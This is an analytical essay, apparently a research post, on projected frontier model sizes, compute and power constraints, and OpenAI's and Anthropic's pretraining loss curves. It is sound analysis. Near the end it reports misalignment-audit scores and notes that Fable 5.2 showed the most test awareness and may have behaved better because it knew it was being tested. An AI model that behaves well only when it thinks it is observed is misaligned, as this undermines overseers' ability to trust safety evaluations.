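Compute explains only part of the jump from 10 trillion to 240 trillion parameters. Compute grows 15-fold between 2026 and 2028, which raises the active parameters 3.9-fold. Nesov also raises the sparsity ratio from 8 to 30, which multiplies the total by 2.7, and the assumed shortage of fresh text roughly doubles it. With a sparsity ratio of 8 and plenty of fresh text, the 2028 model would have about 42 trillion parameters.

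Nesov concludes that from 2028 onwards, training compute will limit model size, rather than the memory available for serving. The systems Nesov expects in 2029 could serve a model with 1,700 trillion parameters, but the training compute supports only 650 trillion. For 2030, the figures are 2,900 trillion and 790 trillion.

The projection already includes a slowdown, with compute for the largest training run growing 3.9-fold a year until 2028 and 2.2-fold a year after that. The 2030 run is only a quarter larger than the 2029 run because Nesov expects developers to reserve their newest systems for customers and train on the previous generation.

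### Half the size for 2027

The projection for 2027 predates Nesov's December revision, in the discussion that backslashN started, which cut the compute for Anthropic's postponed run to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations. At 60 tokens per active parameter, Nesov's new figure for Claude Opus, the best active size is

√(1.5 × 10²⁷ / (6 × 60)) = 2.0 trillion

and a sparsity ratio of 8 gives 16 trillion parameters in total, about half the earlier 30 trillion.

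The model needs only about 120 trillion tokens, fewer than the 200 trillion Nesov thinks exist, so there is no longer a reason to enlarge the model to make up for repeated text. Half of the cut in compute could come from Nesov now assuming training in a 16-bit number format. The other half implies a smaller cluster or a shorter run than Nesov had expected.

Nesov's comment revises only this run. Making the same two changes to the later years would lower the projection to about 100 trillion parameters in 2028 and 600 trillion in 2031. Even in their weakest rumoured form, Nvidia's next racks could serve a model of 110 trillion parameters, just enough for the 2028 projection.

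### Why adding chips eventually stops helping

The calculation so far assumes that twice as many chips do twice as much useful work. This stops being true at some point, because some parts of training have to happen in order. The model processes a batch of tokens, the training program updates the parameters, and only then can the next batch start. Within each step, the layers also have to run one after another.

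A developer can give more chips something to do by making the batch larger. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how the parameters should change, but beyond some point the extra accuracy is of little use. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use an earlier formula for the improvement from one step:

improvement = largest possible improvement / (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

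At the critical batch size, a training step achieves half the largest possible improvement. A batch ten times as large achieves 91 per cent, so ten times the computation gives only 1.8 times the progress.

If the batch can't grow, adding chips gives each one a smaller piece of the work. Most of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. Halving every side of a chip's piece cuts the arithmetic eightfold but the data it has to move only fourfold, so as the pieces shrink, the chip eventually spends most of its time waiting for data. An H100 needs grids about 900 numbers wide to stay busy. Sending data between chips causes the same problem, usually before the pieces get that small.

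Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that searches for the fastest way to divide a three-month training run among any number of chips. It can split the batch, the layers, the experts and the matrices within a layer. Large runs do best with a mixture of these. The table gives the point at which utilization falls below 80 per cent of what a single chip can sustain.

| H100 chips joined by | Dense models | Sparse models |
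|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip servers on an ordinary network | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| The same, with all delays cut tenfold | 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Fast links between all chips | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Fast links between all chips, and delays cut tenfold | 5 × 10³¹ | 10³² |

*Training operations in a three-month run.*

Past these points, adding chips still speeds up training until it reaches an absolute limit, but each added chip contributes less. A model with 100 of the simulator's layers needs 400 sequential multiplications per step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that each multiplication takes at least 9 microseconds, however small each chip's share of the work, so a step takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months allow at most 2.2 billion steps, or 8.8 quadrillion tokens at 4 million tokens per step. At 20 tokens per parameter, the largest dense model trainable in that time has about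 440 trillion parameters, and training it takes 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Nesov's 2031 model is well within this limit. It would train on about 760 trillion tokens, so even with batches of 4 million tokens, each step could take 41 milliseconds.

These thresholds are very rough because they depend on the square of the batch size divided by the number of layers, and nobody has published good evidence on how either should grow in very large models. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that the critical batch size grows as the sixth root of compute. DeepSeek reported growth closer to the cube root, which would move the first threshold from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that too optimistic. Wider models with fewer layers would also raise the thresholds, if they learned equally well. But the simulator leaves out chip failures and uneven loads among the experts, so real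 clusters will do somewhat worse.

### What larger scale-up systems have changed

The paper's main figures describe servers of eight chips, but developers now have racks of 72. A newer chip doesn't necessarily raise the threshold. The H100's threshold for dense models is lower than the older A100's (3 × 10²⁸) because Nvidia tripled the server's arithmetic speed but only doubled its network bandwidth.

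Joining more chips with fast links does raise the threshold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also give a simplified formula that treats a whole server as one chip and considers only bandwidth. Under this formula, the threshold grows as the square of the server's speed if its memory and outside links speed up in proportion. By Nesov's figures, a GB200 rack is about 22 times as fast as an H100 server, which would raise the threshold about 500-fold, to 10³¹ operations. Delays would then become the tighter limit, at about 3 × 10³⁰. If the outside links were only half as fast relative to the rack's arithmetic, the threshold would be 6 × 10²⁹.

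Nobody has tested such runs, and the formula doesn't account for traffic inside the rack. But both results are above Nesov's 2031 run, and Google's largest systems connect far more chips than a GB200 rack does.

Present models are far below these limits. Even Epoch AI's outside estimate for GPT-6 Astra is about a twentieth of the lowest threshold in the table. Developers should also run out of money before they reach these limits. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10³⁰ operations on H100s would have cost over a trillion dollars.

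### Power, chips and capital

OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 a year earlier and 0.2 the year before that. Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts, according to an internal OpenAI memo. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) collects these figures, along with outside forecasts that each company would reach 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Nesov's forecast of 3 to 4 gigawatts for the same date excludes the chips that cloud companies use to serve the developers' models. The single training run Nesov projects for 2031 would need almost six times as much power as OpenAI had for all its work in 2025.

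Chip production is growing more slowly than the leading developers' use of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, while OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year. Supply is also uneven. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, doubled the computing power of its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That favours Google and Anthropic, which use TPUs. On the same page, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2. By the square-root rule, a training run there would support a model about a quarter the size of one trained for the same time on Colossus 2.

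OpenAI and Anthropic could grow faster than the industry because they started with a small share of its compute. Together they used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. In a simple illustration from Epoch AI, the two start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples. Their share would reach about 40 per cent after two and a half years and 80 per cent after five.

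After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, which is nearly 1 per cent of world output and takes most of the operating profits of the largest cloud companies. Epoch AI calculates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require spending to more than double every year, even as computation gets cheaper. Doubling every year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring spending to $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks that is feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth.

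### How much goes to the largest run

A developer can train a larger model without waiting for more chips by giving one run a larger share of the chips it has. In Nesov's projection, the largest run uses about a quarter to a third of a company's power in most years. The rest goes to experiments, reinforcement learning and serving customers.

Anthropic seems to have used far less than that for most of its models. Epoch AI estimates that the company had computing power equal to at least 1 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilization and 16-bit precision, a million H100s do about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in three months. The limit of 10²⁶ operations that Kaplan gave for most of the 2026 Claude models is about 3 per cent of that total, though the company trains several models a year.

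Nesov's estimate for the January run, 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, is a larger but still modest share: about 12 per cent of three months' capacity if Anthropic quadrupled its computing power during 2026, as Epoch AI expected. Giving the run half of Anthropic's chips would raise its compute about fourfold and double the best model size. But that would leave far fewer chips to serve customers, whose payments fund the next cluster, so total compute alone doesn't explain why the model isn't twice as large.

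### Runs that developers postpone

Safety concerns can delay a training run even when the chips are ready. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic, which he leads, had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company wanted time to address safety and security concerns. It planned to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

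One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) questioned whether the pause was a real sacrifice, asking if Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later training stages anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities to safety, and that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn.

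Either way, a delay this short has little effect on model size. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) estimates that compute for the largest runs grows 4.6-fold a year. At that rate, compute grows by about 19 per cent in six weeks, and active parameters by about 9 per cent.

A lasting agreement could matter more. Amodei wants legislation to govern the pace of frontier development. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Such a limit wouldn't cap size directly, because a developer can reach the same loss with a smaller model and more text. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a company could keep making its models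 more capable without crossing the limit.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

In its middle scenario from May 2025, Epoch AI expected training compute to keep growing 4.6-fold a year until 2030, when the largest training cluster would cost $200 billion. Shortages of power and chips would then slow the growth in spending to 20 per cent a year. If chips also keep improving by about 30 per cent a year for the same money, compute would grow only 1.6-fold a year. The best active size would grow by about 25 per cent a year, instead of doubling as it does on the present trend. Epoch AI's other scenarios put the cluster at $30 billion and $1 trillion, a range that corresponds to a nearly sixfold difference in active parameters.

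Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, expected the slowdown sooner. They used OpenAI's spending forecasts, which implied that its compute would grow at close to the usual rate until about 2028 and more slowly after that. They estimated how this would affect the length of software tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In their model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. AI that succeeds half the time on month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029.

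Those dates depend on Whitfill and colleagues' strong assumption that only compute for experiments drives better algorithms. This rules out AI speeding up research without more chips, and they say their model would stop working if that happened. Their spending figures also predate the quarter in which Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. OpenAI's president has since testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025.

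Epoch AI argues that slower growth in compute would not be a "wall" that stops progress. Even with flat spending, the stock of chips would keep growing for years, newer chips would be better, and developers could still train new models with the compute they had. Better methods can also reduce the compute needed. Nesov guesses that techniques that became available during 2026 are worth about a threefold increase in compute. If so, a developer could match Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with a third of its training compute and, at the same number of tokens per parameter, about 40 per cent fewer active parameters. Models could then keep improving during a compute slowdown while their size grew slowly or not at all.

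## Whether larger models still gain

Money, chips and power determine how large a model a developer can train, but not whether the larger model will be better. A larger model may predict text more accurately, do more useful work, or both.

### What the loss formula predicts

With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, a compute-optimal dense model trained with 10²⁴ operations has a loss 0.142 above the floor set by the unpredictability of text. At 10²⁶ operations the gap is 0.062, and at 10²⁸ it is 0.027. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes 56 per cent of the remaining gap, so the loss keeps falling, but by less each time. The second increase takes a hundred times as much additional compute as the first and reduces the loss by less than half as much.

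This holds only if the data grows with the model. The best model for 10²⁶ operations trains on about 17 trillion tokens. An infinitely large model trained on the same text would still be 0.030 above the floor, so adding parameters alone could close at most about half of the gap.

The formula has no natural stopping point. The number of synapses, or connections between nerve cells, in the brain is no guide to the best size for a language model, though people sometimes treat it as one. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and Nesov's 10-trillion-parameter model for 2026 has about a tenth as many parameters. But a synapse changes over time in ways that a single stored number doesn't capture, and nobody knows how many parameters it would take to imitate one. The brain also learns from much less text. A person hears perhaps a few hundred million words while growing up, which at 20 tokens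 per parameter would suit a model of 10 to 20 million parameters. Either the brain learns far more from each word or it relies heavily on its other senses and on what it inherits.

### OpenAI's loss curve

The losses of real frontier models are better evidence than a formula, but for years the leading developers kept them secret. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* still listed as an open question whether the returns from pretraining were mostly gone.

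*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports OpenAI's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tested 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of their training. The results are in log-perplexity, another name for pretraining loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that this is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

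GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 0.761 and an unreleased model from November scored 0.732. These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a 37 per cent chance, GPT-6.2 Astra 47 per cent and the unreleased model 48 per cent.

Most of this improvement is recent. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models' losses over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. METR puts the speed-up at 4 to 10 times.

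Pachocki also matched levels of loss to abilities (杨, 2026, *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*). At a loss of about 0.99, a model could hold a fluent conversation. At 0.91 it could reason usefully in steps, which made OpenAI's later reasoning models possible. Large gains in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics came below 0.8, and at about 0.76 models began to solve long-standing open problems. Pachocki expects new abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but can't say which. These abilities also depended on training after pretraining, so the loss levels show when a base model was good enough for that training to produce them, not what it could do by itself.

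The measurements are open to some doubt. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect comparisons across that change, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. The tokenizer change can't explain the break in 2026, which came much later. Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape was an artefact, because newer models train on more code and OpenAI tested them on code. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested open-weight models on code, web text and other material. The three sets of scores correlated strongly, so the choice of code probably matters less than Ord feared.

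### Anthropic's loss curve

Kaplan published Anthropic's curve two weeks later. Anthropic uses its own test data and units, so its losses can't be compared with OpenAI's. Kaplan also gave the models' scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. The table shows some of the figures that 机器之心 took from the charts.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
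|---|---|---|
| *OpenAI* | | |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| *Anthropic* | | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

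The index scores aren't strictly comparable between the companies either, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in their public set-up.

Anthropic's loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 (0.313, March 2023) to Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), then by about 0.025 a year to Mythos Preview (0.250, April 2026). The much steeper curve that 机器之心 describes for 2026 depends on the unreleased models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2, its best public model, in November (not September, as 机器之心 reports), so the loss fell at a rate of 0.022 a year over the seven months from Mythos Preview. The rate is 0.043 a year if measured to the internal model of November instead. Cotra and Denain left OpenAI's unreleased model out of their fit, and with unreleased models excluded, Anthropic shows no speed-up like OpenAI's.

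Both curves rule out the idea that pretraining had stopped improving. They don't show that larger size was the cause.

### Why the curves don't isolate size

Both companies plotted loss against time, and many things changed over that time. Raschka wished for the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That plot still wouldn't separate the effect of more parameters from the effect of more training tokens, and neither company published its parameter or token counts.

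On LessWrong, gw (2026) proposed a fairly ordinary explanation for OpenAI's sudden improvement in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. In March 2026 it finished the model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president described as two years of research arriving at once. It could then have used the chips it had accumulated for several larger runs in quick succession. If gw is right, part of the steep fall came from catching up, which OpenAI can't repeat, and size, data and better methods all contributed.

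The unknown floor makes it even harder to convert a fall in loss into an amount of compute. Besiroglu and colleagues' constants for text and those in *Scaling Laws for Code* both imply that the part of the loss above the floor shrinks roughly as C^−0.18, where C is training compute. At that rate, the fall in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra would take 2.6 times the compute if the floor is zero, about 11 times if it is 0.5, and about 100 times if it is 0.65. With no improvement in methods, the matching increases in active parameters would be 1.6-fold, 3.4-fold and tenfold.

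Methods did improve, and data may have mattered most. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of published training recipes and public data sets from 2019 to 2025. They compared scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks, because losses aren't comparable between models trained on different data. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data improved scores as much as 12 times the compute would have, and newer models as much as 3.7 times. The experiments were far smaller than a frontier run, but they show that loss and ability can improve a great deal without larger models.

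### Large models and their smaller siblings

Comparing models that one company built at about the same time removes some of these differences. GPT-4.5 was much larger than GPT-4o by outside estimates, and neither had the reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. GPT-4.5's loss was 0.028 lower and its index score was 10 points higher. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing almost no improvement in pretraining from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 except for GPT-4.5, and puts GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, at about the same loss as GPT-4.5. Greater size seems to have given GPT-4.5 a lower loss in early 2025 than OpenAI's smaller models reached for some time.

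The gap between Anthropic's best released models is much smaller. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 went through post-training, the stages after pretraining, in the same batch. Fable 5.2 has the larger base model. Its loss is 0.006 lower and its index score is 2 points higher. The commenter dprkay cites a METR trend of 29 points a year for Anthropic's models, while Ivanov gives 16.6 for the whole industry. At those rates, Fable 5.2's 2-point lead equals about four to six weeks of progress.

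Those two points may understate what size contributes. If Anthropic distilled Opus 5.5 from a larger model, as Nesov suspects it did with Opus 5, some of Opus's score came from that larger model. The index also averages many tests, so Fable 5.2's advantage on the hardest work could be bigger. The two points could also overstate the contribution of size, since Fable 5.2 may have had better data or more training compute per parameter.

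Kaplan also reported this group's scores in an automated audit for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 3.10, Opus 5.5 2.79 and Fable 5.2 2.67, so the scores improve as the base models get larger and stronger. Kaplan called this trend preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also scored highest for awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

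dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's index scores and expected a substantial jump when the Mythos class arrived, followed by a moderately faster trend. METR rejects the idea that there was only a jump. With a slope 1.63 times as steep after Mythos, dprkay's version fits the points well, but it relies on guesses about which unnamed models belong to the class.

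Google DeepMind attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organizational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The developer's own explanation supports spending more on training, but it's weak evidence for larger models because the extra compute could have gone into more parameters, more training text or reinforcement learning.

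### Gains without a lower loss

The strongest evidence that size matters less is that some models improved while their loss barely changed. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 differ by only 0.002 in loss, but their index scores rise from 127 to 149. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have the same loss to three decimal places, but scores rose by about 10 points across the three versions. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning seem to explain most of these gains.

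In 2025, reinforcement learning was also a cheaper way to improve a model than a larger pretraining run. o3 beat GPT-4o by 22 points when, according to SemiAnalysis, developers were spending little on reinforcement learning compared with pretraining. GPT-4.5 gained 10 points from a much larger pretraining run. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound. Opus 5.5 fits this, since it has a higher loss than Anthropic's internal model from August but also a higher index score.

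AI progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index rose 90 per cent faster after April 2024. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* notes that developers increased reinforcement learning, reasoning and computation at run time within the same few months, so the speed-up is hard to attribute to any one of them. One of its four measures, a test that allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no speed-up. Recent reinforcement learning hasn't emphasized that setting.

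nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up roughly twofold, once, at different times. OpenAI did so in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic's break was the same effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later. OpenAI's much faster fall in loss during 2026 has had no matching effect on its index scores, by METR's analysis.

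Ivanov made the most useful attempt to separate progress due to better pretraining from other progress. The study predicted the index scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models from each base model's loss and the release date. The models had between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters and were released from January 2025 to July 2026. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress (interval 35 to 75 per cent) would have happened without better pretraining. The rest was associated with lower loss, which combines the effects of size, data and methods. Ivanov doubts that the share applies reliably to closed models.

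It is unclear how far a developer can go without a better base model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think existing base models may already be good enough for further post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Redwood Research warned in 2025 that progress might slow once reinforcement learning used most of the available compute. AI Futures Project, in *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, considers it plausible that the quality of the problems and rewards sets a ceiling on performance. If so, larger models would gain less from reinforcement learning than smaller ones because they start closer to the ceiling.

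Pachocki's account of GPT-4 is a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning can replace pretraining. OpenAI could build its reasoning models only once a base model could reason in steps, and that ability came with lower loss.

### The same ability from less compute

Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that they cut it by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, if tokens per parameter stay the same, a developer could match last year's best model with about 40% as many active parameters.

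Other estimates vary widely. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the compute requirement halved every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain each year. If Patel and Han's gains from data and models multiply, they total 44-fold over six years, or only about 1.9-fold a year. Some methods may help only in large training runs, so small experiments would miss their benefits. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* asks whether this progress would have looked slower if developers had never built their large data centres.

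Estimates of catch-up progress, meaning how quickly it gets cheaper to match an existing model's performance, go as high as 16- to 26-fold a year. These probably overstate how fast pretraining is improving, because newer models are more likely to have had reasoning training, and developers may have tuned them for the benchmarks or let test questions leak into their training data. All of these raise scores without reducing the number of parameters needed to predict text well.

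Knowledge may be an exception, since Li's quiz showed no such gain in recall of obscure facts. A small model from 2026 may therefore match a large one from 2024 at mathematics but recall fewer obscure facts.

Kaplan puts the most weight on methods. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan thinks a developer might stay at the frontier in future without using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single run. A run of that size could still train a model with several hundred billion active parameters and, if the model is sparse enough, many trillions in total.

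The usual reply is that better methods also help large models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* plots ability as a line that rises with training compute. A better method shifts the whole line, so a developer can reach the same ability with less compute or greater ability with the same compute. If a sixfold improvement in methods works like six times the compute, it cuts the loss above its floor by about 27 per cent with no extra compute. If compute also grows 4.6-fold, as it has each year for the largest runs, the total cut is 45 per cent and the best active size roughly doubles. Models that match last year's ability can therefore shrink while the largest models keep growing.

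Better data could even favour larger models at a fixed budget. If Patel and Han's 12-fold gain means each token is as useful as 12 old ones, and if each parameter is now as useful as 3.7 old ones, the best model for the same compute is nearly twice as large. With Besiroglu and colleagues' constants, the change in data raises the best size 3.6-fold and the change in models lowers it 1.9-fold. This is a large extrapolation from the formula. DeepSeek's finding that better text needs fewer tokens per parameter supports the result, but Meta's fit for Llama 3 gave more tokens per parameter than Chinchilla's, despite newer data.

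### When extra quality is not worth its price

A larger model can be better and still not be worth building. *When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) compares language models to airliners. Planes had become faster and larger for years before the Boeing 747, and many people expected supersonic travel to follow. Sixty years later, airliners still resemble the 747, because crossing the Atlantic in half the time was not worth the cost and the noise.

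Raffel expects something similar for models. Training costs have grown about fivefold a year, and OpenAI's leaked accounts suggest it spends roughly $10 billion on training. By the loss formula, five times the compute removes only a quarter of the loss above the floor. Many users may not notice that improvement, since everyday requests such as recipes don't require a model that can settle mathematical conjectures. Raffel suspects that a "big enough" model is much smaller than today's largest and would rather see developers shrink models that are already good enough.

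Raffel's programming example is less convincing as an argument about size. Simon Willison asked Fable to fix a small fault in a web page, and it built an elaborate system for running the page and taking screenshots before changing two lines. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done better. That may be true, but the example mainly shows that Fable lacked the right tools and did far more work than the fix needed. Raffel offers better evidence in reporting that some open-weight models that run on home computers approach the coding ability of closed models from late 2025.

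The argument is strongest for tasks that models already do well, such as writing a taco recipe, where there is little left to improve. It is weaker for tasks like proving an open conjecture, where an attempt is worth nothing until a model can complete the proof. On these harder tasks a small fall in loss may matter a great deal, as it seems to have done when the loss of OpenAI's models fell to about 0.76. The value of a larger model therefore depends on how much customers, or the developer's own researchers, will pay for work that smaller models can't do.

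The airliner comparison also leaves out how fast AI gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year, and the cost of supersonic flight never fell nearly that fast. An ability that is too expensive today could be affordable in two years, though by then a smaller model may be able to provide it.
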